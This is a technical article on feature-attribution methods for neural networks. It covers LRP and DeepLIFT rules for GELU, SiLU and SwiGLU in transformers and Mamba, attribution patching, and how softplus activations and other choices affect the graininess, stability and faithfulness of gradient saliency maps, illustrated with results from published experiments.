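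*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalence for each type of layer in a transformer. An experimenter can therefore compute LRP as gradient × input on a network in which a few terms are treated as constants. The weighted sums then don't need ε, because the calculation never divides by them. The biases still absorb part of the relevance. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this shortcut to score the inputs of forecasting models.

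### The half rule for SwiGLU

SwiGLU computes two weighted sums, a and b, and outputs SiLU(a) · b. Even with the gate of SiLU held constant, this product creates a new problem. At a = 1 and b = 3, the output is 0.73 × 3 = 2.19. Gradient × input credits each factor with the whole product:

| Rule | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient × input | 2.78 | 2.19 | 4.98 |
| gate of SiLU held constant | 2.19 | 2.19 | 4.39 |
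| gate held constant, plus half rule | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.19 |
| all relevance to b | 0 | 2.19 | 2.19 |

The half rule divides the relevance equally between the two factors of a product. The implementation replaces the product p with 0.5 · p + [0.5 · p]_const, which has the same value but half the derivative, because the second term is treated as a constant.

Halving both scores doesn't change which factor ranks higher, but it can change the final map because transformers have skip connections, so some paths from input to output cross many products and others cross none. Without the half rule, a path through ten products would count 1,024 times as much as it should relative to a path that bypasses them.

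### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on a task where we can guess what a good map should highlight. They took about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a misleading noun stands between the subject and the verb, as in "the labels on the bottle are". For each sentence where the model chose the right verb form, they used each method to explain the difference between the logits of the singular and plural forms. The table gives the percentage of maps in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words).

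| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |
| gradient × input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| size of the gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7 | 69.0 |

Both LRP versions did much better than gradient × input on all three models and on the larger model that Arras and colleagues tested from each family. The task is a reasonable check, but a model could also get the right number from a word other than the subject, in which case a correct map would count as a mistake.

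The two LRP versions use the same identity rule for activation functions but treat attention differently. Attention is the step where a transformer computes how much information each token takes from the others. The version labelled LRP holds the attention weights constant. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half of the relevance to the attention weights and passes it back through the softmax that produced them. On Llama, the result was 69.0% with LRP and 88.4% with AttnLRP, so the rules for products and softmax can matter a great deal even when the activation rule stays the same.

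ALTI-Logit's performance is another reason not to credit the identity rule with the whole improvement. The method follows the attention layers back to the input tokens but stops at the blocks that contain the activation functions, so it needs no rule for GELU. It was still the best method on GPT-2. According to Arras and colleagues, the first LRP implementations for transformers, by Ali and colleagues in 2022, also skipped these blocks and did better than gradient × input.

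### How much does the activation rule contribute?

The clearest answer comes from work on Mamba, an architecture that reads a sequence step by step and keeps an internal state. Its blocks contain SiLU units, a multiplicative gate, and a state update whose coefficients depend on the input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote a rule for each: the identity rule for SiLU, the half rule for the gate, and constant coefficients for the state update. They then removed one rule at a time.

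Each map's score is the area between two curves. Both curves show the logit of the predicted class as input features are removed, one from most to least relevant and the other in the reverse order. A higher score means that the map ranked the features better.

| Rules in use | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| without the identity rule for SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
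| without the half rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| without the state rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Dropping the identity rule lowered the score by only about 2% on each task. Dropping the half rule lowered it by 13% and 15%, and dropping the state rule by 71% and 97%. Ordinary gradient × input scored close to zero on both tasks, as random scores did, so nearly all of the improvement depends on rules other than the identity rule.

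However, the effect of each rule depends on which others are present. A basic version of LRP, with a special rule only for the normalisation layers, scored 2.548 on ImageNet, while the version that lacked only the state rule scored 0.144. The 2% might therefore be larger in another combination.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared the half rule with giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The half rule did better, scoring 1.978 against 1.577 on the reviews and 4.715 against 3.592 on ImageNet. In the earlier LSTM experiments, giving half to the gate was nearly useless and giving everything to the signal worked best. The gates' activation functions may explain the difference. An LSTM gate uses a sigmoid, which can make LRP scores explode, whereas the Mamba gate uses a SiLU, which can't. One could test this by replacing the identity rule for the LSTM's sigmoid with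 a rule that leaves out the sigmoid's output of 0.5 at zero.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives LRP rules by treating the backward pass as a game between two players. It reports a similar ablation for attention on ViT-B/16, an image transformer. Using the ordinary gradient through the attention blocks, instead of holding the attention weights constant, reduced the map's object-localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624.

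### Tracing components inside a language model

Researchers also use these rules to find the parts of a network that cause a particular answer. The direct method is activation patching, in which they run the model on one prompt, replace a single component's output with its output for another prompt, and measure how much the logits change. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the change with less compute by multiplying the difference between the two outputs by the gradient.

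*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces that gradient with the corresponding LRP multiplier. The paper uses 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to name the person who receives an object. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two people's roles. The table gives the correlation between each estimate and the result of activation patching. MLP blocks are the fully connected parts of a transformer, which contain the activation functions.

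| Model | MLP outputs: gradient | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: gradient | Attention outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |

The improvement for GPT-2's MLP outputs is very large. The attention rules can't explain it, because RelP applied rules only to GPT-2's activation functions and normalisation layers. The normalisation layers divide each token's values by their standard deviation, which the normalisation rule holds constant.

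Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't report any run that used only one of these rules, so we can't tell how much each contributed. They cite an earlier analysis in which Neel Nanda, one of the co-authors, attributed many of the gradient's errors to normalisation.

Even for a single GELU unit, there is also little reason to expect the identity rule to be more accurate than the gradient every time. Suppose z = 1 on the first prompt. If z = 0 on the second, the output falls by 0.84, as the LRP multiplier predicts, while the gradient predicts a fall of 1.08. If z = 2 on the second prompt instead, the output rises by 1.11, which is closer to the gradient's prediction of 1.08 than to LRP's 0.84. The identity rule is exact when z changes to zero, but two realistic prompts rarely differ in that way.

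### Softened gates in ReLU networks

A ReLU network can also use a gradual gate, like those of GELU and SiLU, in its backward pass. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) leaves the forward pass unchanged and replaces the ReLU's gate of 0 or 1 with a smooth one such as Φ(z/τ), where τ controls the softness. At the paper's setting of τ = 0.6, a unit with z = 0.3 would pass back 69% of the signal and a unit with z = −0.3 would pass back 31%.

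They justify this as an average over similar images. If z is normally distributed around its current value with standard deviation τ, the unit is active for a fraction Φ(z/τ) of those images. However, relevance is no longer conserved, because a unit with an output of zero now sends a signal back. If τ were very large, every gate would be about 0.5, and in a plain chain of ReLU layers the backward signal would be the same for every image.

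Satkiewicz and colleagues compared gradients with their version on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used each in four procedures, including a single map and SmoothGrad, and evaluated the results on five measures. On two ReLU networks, ResNet-50 and VGG11, their version was better in 33 of 40 comparisons. For single maps on ResNet-50, the average infidelity fell from 83.3 to 6.0, and the correlation between the map's scores and the effect of altering image patches rose from 0.24 to 0.39. With SmoothGrad the correlation didn't improve (0.33 for both), perhaps because averaging over noisy copies already does much the same as softening the gates.

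Satkiewicz and colleagues also tested PVT, an image transformer. There they held the gradual gates constant without otherwise changing them, which is the identity rule again. Their version was better in 13 of 20 comparisons and worse in five. But they also held the attention weights and normalisation statistics constant, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the activation rule either.

### DeepLIFT with GELU

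The Rescale rule needs no special treatment for GELU. Its multiplier is still the average slope between the baseline sum z̄ and the current sum z:

(z · Φ(z) − z̄ · Φ(z̄)) / (z − z̄).

With a zero baseline and no biases, DeepLIFT's multiplier for GELU is Φ(z), the same as LRP's. With biases, the two methods differ. For example, a GELU unit with one input of 2, a weight of 1 and a bias of −1 has z = 1 and z̄ = −1. Its output rises from −0.16 at the baseline to 0.84, a change of exactly 1.

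| Method | Multiplier | Score of the input |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| LRP | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| gradient × input | 1.08 | 2.17 |

The DeepLIFT score equals the change in the output. The LRP score is larger because LRP also assigns −0.84 to the bias, and the two must sum to the output of 0.84.

Unlike LRP's multipliers, DeepLIFT's can also be negative. GELU falls from −0.05 at z̄ = −2 to −0.16 at z = −1, so the multiplier is −0.11. This correctly reflects the fall, but it means that DeepLIFT and LRP can disagree in sign in a network with biases.

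DeepLIFT's multiplier has a clear advantage for activation patching because it exactly predicts the change in a GELU unit's output when the second prompt is the baseline, whether the input z moves from 1 to 0 or from 1 to 2. The estimate for the whole model can still be wrong because attention and normalisation combine several changing values.

For SwiGLU, DeepLIFT needs the separate product rule from its 2016 version. If both factors are zero at the baseline, that rule assigns half of the product to each, as the half rule does. The MLP blocks of Llama models have no biases, so with a baseline of all-zero token vectors, DeepLIFT and LRP use the same multipliers throughout these blocks. The choice between the methods matters more for BERT and GPT-2, which do have biases.

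There is little direct evidence on how well DeepLIFT works with GELU. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested DeepLIFT as a comparison method on PVT, where it didn't achieve the best average on any of their five main measures. They used the version in Captum, a PyTorch library, so the result also depends on how Captum handles GELU, attention and normalisation.

### What random weights do to the difference

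Neither GELU nor SiLU is positively homogeneous, so the scale of the random weights can affect a randomisation test even in a plain network without biases. In the earlier example with 784 inputs, LRP and the gradient have opposite signs for GELU units whose input is below −0.75. Only about 0.4% of units in the first hidden layer would be in this range if the weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 30% with He weights.

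With very small random weights, LRP and DeepLIFT would produce almost the same maps, as they would with tanh. For GELU and SiLU, this is because every gate would be close to 0.5. Anyone comparing the two methods on a GELU network should therefore report the scale of the weights. Binder and colleagues tested EfficientNet-B0, which uses SiLU, only with He initialisation.

*Playing the Network Backward* also suggests comparing the distributions of paths that the backward signal takes through a network, not just the final maps. Under cascading randomisation, these distributions distinguished trained from randomised networks even where the maps stayed similar.

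### Checking which rule the software uses

Many researchers use a ready-made package instead of writing these rules. Arras and colleagues report that LRP packages such as Zennit, iNNvestigate and LXT replace the ordinary backward pass with explicit LRP rules. Their own software, LRPx, uses the constants described above. It computed AttnLRP 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT on BERT and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama.

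A package that replaces the backward pass has to recognise each activation function. If it doesn't recognise GELU, it may stop with an error or use the ordinary derivative without a warning. The second is worse because the map looks normal but mixes two methods. This can happen even if a package supports GELU layers, because PyTorch programmers can also apply GELU as a plain function, which a package that attaches its rules to layers will miss.

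The one-unit network from the DeepLIFT example works as a test for any of these packages, and for the versions of DeepLIFT in Captum and SHAP. With an input of 2, a weight of 1, a bias of −1 and a baseline of 0, the score reveals the rule:

| Score with GELU | Score with SiLU | Rule in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | DeepLIFT (Rescale) |
| 1.68 | 1.46 | LRP, with a share for the bias |
| 0.84 | 0.73 | LRP, with the bias left out of the denominator |
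| 2.17 | 1.86 | ordinary gradient × input |

The test should apply the activation function the same way the real network does, whether as a layer or as a plain function. Otherwise the package could pass the test and still use the gradient on the real network.

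## Does the activation function change plain gradient maps?

A plain gradient map uses the derivative of each activation function, so changing the activation function affects the map directly. LRP and DeepLIFT replace that derivative with a different multiplier. A smoother activation function usually makes a plain gradient map look less grainy and makes it less sensitive to small changes in the image. The size of the effect depends on the architecture, though, and a smoother map can be a worse description of the network.

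### Why ReLU gradients jump

In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the gradient stays the same as the image changes, as long as no unit switches on or off. When a small change in the image switches a unit, the gradient jumps. A deep network has a huge number of these switching points, so two nearly identical images can have quite different gradient maps.

Softplus rounds off the corner that causes the jump. Its general form has a parameter β that sets the sharpness of the corner:

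f(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

With β = 1, this is the softplus function from the earlier examples, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. Its slope, which multiplies the backward signal in a gradient map, is sigmoid(βz):

| z | ReLU | β = 100 | β = 10 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
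| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

If z rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the ReLU slope jumps from 0 to 1. The softplus slope rises by 0.46 with β = 100 and by only 0.005 with β = 1. The softplus slope changes by at most β/4 times the change in z. The limit is 0.80 times the change in z for GELU and 0.50 times for SiLU, the same as for softplus with β = 3.2 and β = 2.

An experimenter can replace ReLU with softplus in a trained network only when computing the map. The predictions then come from the original network, but the map is the gradient of a slightly different one. Alternatively, the experimenter can train a network with softplus from the start. The map is then the exact gradient of the network in use, but that network may have learned something different from its ReLU counterpart, or be less accurate.

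### Swapping in softplus to undo a manipulation

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how misleading the gradients of ReLU networks can be. They altered a picture of a dog almost imperceptibly until its saliency map looked like the map of a cat picture, while the network's output stayed nearly the same. They found the alteration by gradient descent, minimising

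‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, h the saliency map, g the network's output and γ the weight given to keeping the output unchanged. Gradient descent needs the derivative of the map, which is zero almost everywhere for the gradient of a ReLU network. They therefore swapped in softplus during the search and tested the finished image on the original ReLU network. The manipulation worked for six saliency methods on VGG-16, with 100 images for each method, and they obtained comparable results on three other architectures.

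Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use a network with two units to show how the map can change while the output doesn't. Apart from a constant factor, the network computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At (0.1, −0.2) only the second unit is active, so the output is 0.3 and the gradient is (1, −1). At (0.1, 0.2) only the first unit is active, and the output is still 0.3, but the gradient is (1, 1). If we replace ReLU with softplus (β = 1), the gradients become (1.05, −0.10) and (1.05, 0.10), which are much closer together.

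The 2019 paper proves a general limit for softplus networks. As long as the gradient doesn't come too close to zero, its direction changes between two inputs with the same output by at most

β · C · d,

where C depends on the weights and d is the distance between the inputs along the surface on which the output is constant. This surface can be strongly curved, so two images that look alike may be far apart along it. A lower β reduces the curvature and therefore the largest possible change.

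When Dombrowski and colleagues lowered softplus's β, they recovered maps for manipulated images that were close to those for the unaltered ones. They found that a β of about 1 works well. Someone who knows about the swap to softplus can attack the smoothed map directly, but this is considerably harder than attacking the original. Their tests included LRP with the z⁺ rule, but the swap would be a bad idea for ε-LRP because softplus makes its multipliers explode.

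For a single unit, the swap is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies of the image. The slope is the fraction of noisy copies in which the unit is active, as with the softened gates of Satkiewicz and colleagues. Here the noise in z follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve close to the normal one) with a standard deviation of 1.8/β.

The equivalence doesn't extend to whole networks. The noise in z is the pixel noise multiplied by the length of the unit's weight vector, so the same pixel noise corresponds to a different β in each unit. In deep networks, Dombrowski and colleagues observed only that the two methods give similar-looking maps. Changing the activation function needs much less computation, because it takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 of each.

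### Training with softplus

In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues trained networks with softplus instead of swapping it in afterwards. They used a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10. They then added Gaussian noise to the 10,000 test images and measured the Pearson correlation between the gradient maps before and after. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5%, 1% or 2.5% of the pixel value range, which was too little to change the predictions much.

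| Activation function | Test accuracy | Correlation, 0.5% noise | 1% noise | 2.5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 88.6% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| softplus, β = 10 | 88.8% | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| softplus, β = 5 | 88.8% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| softplus, β = 1 | 86.8% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| softplus, β = 0.5 | 85.4% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Softplus with β = 5 made the maps somewhat more stable without reducing accuracy. Values of β at 1 and below made them more stable still, but reduced accuracy by about two to three percentage points. Each setting had only one network, so some of the smaller differences could come from the training seed. The comparison also used the absolute values of the scores, summed over the three colour channels, so it ignored changes of sign.

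Other changes to training also produced these gains. All the networks in the table used weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. With weight decay ten times as strong, a ReLU network reached a correlation of 0.62 at the highest noise level and an accuracy of 86.1%, close to the result for β = 1. Dombrowski and colleagues also penalised curvature directly during training. With β = 10, this raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.73 and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, a better trade-off than lowering β.

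They prove bounds that help explain these results. For softplus networks, the bound on curvature depends on the sizes of the weights and on β, so reducing either lowers the bound. For ReLU networks, the change in the gradient between two inputs with the same output depends on the weights and on the number of corners between them. Weight decay can therefore help even though it doesn't remove the corners.

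The sizes of the weights and β are also partly interchangeable, because

softplus with β = 10 at z = (1/10) · (softplus with β = 1 at 10z).

If a softplus network with β = 1 has zero biases, multiplying its first-layer weights by 10 makes its output exactly 10 times that of a β = 10 network with the original weights, so the two gradient maps rank the pixels in the same way. In a randomisation test on such a network, an initialisation scheme with larger first-layer weights would therefore make the random maps more like those of a ReLU network. Training doesn't seem to rescale the weights in this way, since Dombrowski and colleagues found that networks trained with different values of β had weights of similar size.

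### Measuring how grainy a map is

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measured the graininess of a single map by its expected frequency. They first replaced the scores with their ranks, so that the overall size of the gradient didn't matter, then used a Fourier transform to split the map into patterns of different spatial frequencies. These range from gradual changes across the picture, at low frequencies, to alternation between neighbouring pixels, at high ones. The expected frequency is the average of these frequencies, weighted by each one's share of the map's power. If half the power is at 0.1 cycles per pixel and half is at 0.4, the expected frequency is 0.25.

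Mehrpanah and colleagues trained convolutional networks with ReLU and with softplus at several values of β on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, using ten seeds per dataset. They left out skip connections and batch normalisation, which could have obscured the effect. On average, the expected frequency rose with β and was highest for ReLU. It also varied between seeds, which they attribute to the initial weights.

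They then computed other saliency maps for ReLU networks and softplus networks with β = 0.9 on Imagenette. Their "explanation gap" is the difference between a map's expected frequency and the plain gradient's. The table gives both numbers in the paper's scaled units, which are useful only for comparison.

| Map | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus: expected frequency | Softplus: gap |
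|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

Training with softplus almost halved the expected frequency of the gradient map, making it smoother than any of the ReLU network's maps, including SmoothGrad's. On both networks, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were as grainy as the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation had a gap of zero on the softplus network, probably because the software returned the ordinary gradient, as it may have done for EfficientNet-B0.

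These networks were not very accurate because Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each one when it reached a set validation accuracy (60% for Imagenette, 70% for CIFAR-10 and 80% for Fashion-MNIST). This kept networks with different activation functions comparable, since ReLU networks usually learn faster. When they trained without this limit on Imagenette, networks with a low β ended up less accurate than ReLU networks, and the link between β and graininess was less clear.

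They also derive the effect of β theoretically, by replacing the network with a kernel method, a simpler model that behaves like a very wide network. Some steps in the derivation consider only one training image, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

### DNA patterns with a known answer

The correlations under noise and the expected frequency can't show whether a map highlights the right features. *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations* (Koo and Ploenzke, 2021) uses a task where those features are known. Koo and Ploenzke planted motifs, short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to, in artificial 200-letter sequences and trained convolutional networks to recognise which of 12 motifs were present. The networks differed in their first-layer activation functions, which included the exponential function, eᶻ.

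With exponential activations, about 95% of the first-layer filters in a network with four convolutional layers matched a planted motif. With most other activation functions, almost none did, although the network's accuracy was similar. On real DNA, where the relevant motifs are less completely known, 58% of the exponential filters matched a motif of one of the proteins in the task, compared with 1% of the ReLU filters.

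Koo and Ploenzke also used the filters to locate the planted motifs. They compared the strongest filter response inside each motif with the strongest response elsewhere, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The exponential network averaged 0.89 and the ReLU network 0.39. Searching with the true motifs scored 0.88.

These figures are about filters and their responses, not gradient maps. But Koo and Ploenzke report that saliency methods also recovered motifs better from networks with exponential activations. They also report that a more accurate network did not necessarily give a better map.

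Smoothness can't explain these results, because the slope of the exponential function changes faster and faster as z grows. Koo and Ploenzke suggest that the function forces the first layer to suppress irrelevant patterns, since any that got through would be hugely amplified and the later ReLU layers could not easily correct for them. When they shifted and reshaped ReLU, tanh and sigmoid to resemble the exponential function for inputs between −4 and 4, the modified functions worked about as well. Simply making ReLU 400 times as steep did not help, which makes sense because ReLU is positively homogeneous, so a steeper slope is equivalent to larger weights in the next layer.

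The exponential network learned motifs when its initial weights came from several standard schemes and from normal distributions of many scales. When the standard deviation exceeded 0.75, about 15 times the He value for this layer, far fewer filters matched a motif, but accuracy fell much less. Initialisation can therefore make a network harder to interpret without affecting its predictions much.

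In a network that pooled the first layer's output over large windows, ReLU filters also learned whole motifs, because the later layers could no longer assemble them from fragments. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* includes such a network in its comparison of ReLU and exponential first layers.

### Other causes of noise

Image transformers provide the clearest evidence that the activation function can matter little. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on Imagenette with ReLU and with GELU. The expected frequency of the gradient map was 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, so the smoother function gave a slightly grainier map. They conclude that the transformer architecture affects graininess more than the activation function does. GELU also has a much sharper corner than softplus with β = 0.9, so we would expect a smaller difference than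 in their convolutional networks.

In those convolutional networks, batch normalisation made the maps considerably grainier and skip connections made them slightly grainier, while depth had little effect. This does not necessarily contradict Balduzzi and colleagues' finding that skip connections preserve structure in the gradient. They compared gradients for different inputs, whereas expected frequency describes neighbouring pixels in one map, so a network could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

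Some noise would remain even in a network without activation functions. *Smooth Deep Saliency* is about noise from convolutions that reduce the size of the image. Suppose a filter has the weights (a, b, c) and moves two pixels at a time. Every second pixel is in the middle of one window and is multiplied by b. Each pixel in between is at the edge of two windows and is multiplied by a in one and c in the other. If the gradient at the layer's output is 1 everywhere, the gradient at its input alternates between b and a + c along the row. In two dimensions, this produces a regular grid pattern that depends on the step size and the filter, and softplus would not remove it.

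The choice of saliency method can also matter more than the activation function. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) modifies integrated gradients so that sudden changes in the gradient affect the map less. At each step along the path from the baseline to the image, the method, ERIG, squares each pixel's gradient, divides the result by a constant τ and applies a softmax. The resulting weights distribute the change in the output among the pixels.

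They measured the largest relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the image, using 50 random perturbations for each of 100 images. Lower values mean a more stable map. The table shows four of their networks with the activation functions that these architectures normally use:

| Network | Activation function | Integrated gradients | ERIG | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 30.3 | 1.1 | 28-fold |
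| EfficientNet | SiLU | 18.8 | 1.3 | 15-fold |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 20.6 | 4.9 | 4-fold |
| DeiT3 | GELU | 42.1 | 0.8 | 56-fold |

The maps of the ReLU network, ResNet101, were neither the least stable initially nor the least improved. The two GELU networks had the smallest and the largest improvement, so the activation function alone doesn't predict the result. The theory behind ERIG assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate, which isn't true of ReLU networks. The method still made the ResNet101 maps more stable. These networks also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of the activation function.

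### Is a smoother map more faithful?

A smoothed map can be more useful than the exact gradient for changes of a realistic size. Suppose a ReLU unit has z = 0.05. Its slope is 1, which is exactly right for tiny changes. But if z falls by 0.5, the output falls by only 0.05, while if z rises by 0.5, the output rises by 0.5. The average slope over this range is 0.55. Softplus with β = 1 has a slope of 0.51 at z = 0.05, which is close to that average.

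Smoothing can also hide a real effect. In the network with two units, moving x₂ from −0.2 to −1 raises the output by 0.8, from 0.3 to 1.1. The ReLU gradient of −1 predicts this increase exactly, while the smoothed gradient of −0.10 predicts an increase of only 0.08. The output also rises if x₂ increases far enough, so the positive and negative gradients nearly cancel when averaged, and the smoothed map makes x₂ look unimportant.

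Swapping in softplus only to compute the map can also change how the network behaves. With β = 1, a unit with z = 0 outputs 0.69 instead of 0, and such differences can add up over many units and layers. Experimenters should therefore check that the altered network still predicts the same classes for the same images. If it doesn't, its gradient is a poor explanation of the original prediction.

Mehrpanah and colleagues defined the explanation gap to measure this kind of discrepancy, but it compares only the maps' frequencies. Mirroring a gradient map from left to right would leave its expected frequency unchanged, so the gap would be zero even though nearly every score would be in the wrong place. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a method has preserved the gradient map, although a large gap does show that the method has changed it. The paper reports the gap for existing saliency methods,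 not for replacing ReLU with softplus in a trained network.

Stability under noise also doesn't prove faithfulness, because a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable. In the 2020 experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, the most stable maps of the ReLU network without weight decay came from LRP with the z⁺ rule and guided backpropagation, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.78 at the highest noise level. The plain gradient reached only 0.32. Yet, unlike the plain gradient, those two methods produce maps that barely change when the upper layers are random.

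ERIG's results show a similar mismatch. It was on average about 55 times as stable as the next-best method on ImageNet, but its average lead was only 0.44% on tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores. Myana and colleagues warn that low noise and high stability don't guarantee a faithful map.

Part of ERIG's stability may come from nearly equal weights. At the usual setting of τ = 3, a pixel with a gradient of 0.1 gets a weight only 0.3% larger than a pixel with a gradient of zero. If most gradients are this small, every pixel receives nearly the same score, and changes in the map look tiny relative to that shared amount. Subtracting the average score from each map before comparing them would show how stable the remaining pattern is.

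To test whether replacing ReLU with softplus makes a map more faithful, an experimenter could compute the plain and softplus-smoothed gradient maps of one ReLU network. Each map would then be used to predict how the original network's output responds to changes in the image, from barely visible noise to blurred patches. The plain map should be more accurate for the smallest changes, and the smoothed map might be more accurate for larger ones. If so, the size of change at which the smoothed map becomes more accurate would also indicate a suitable β for softplus.
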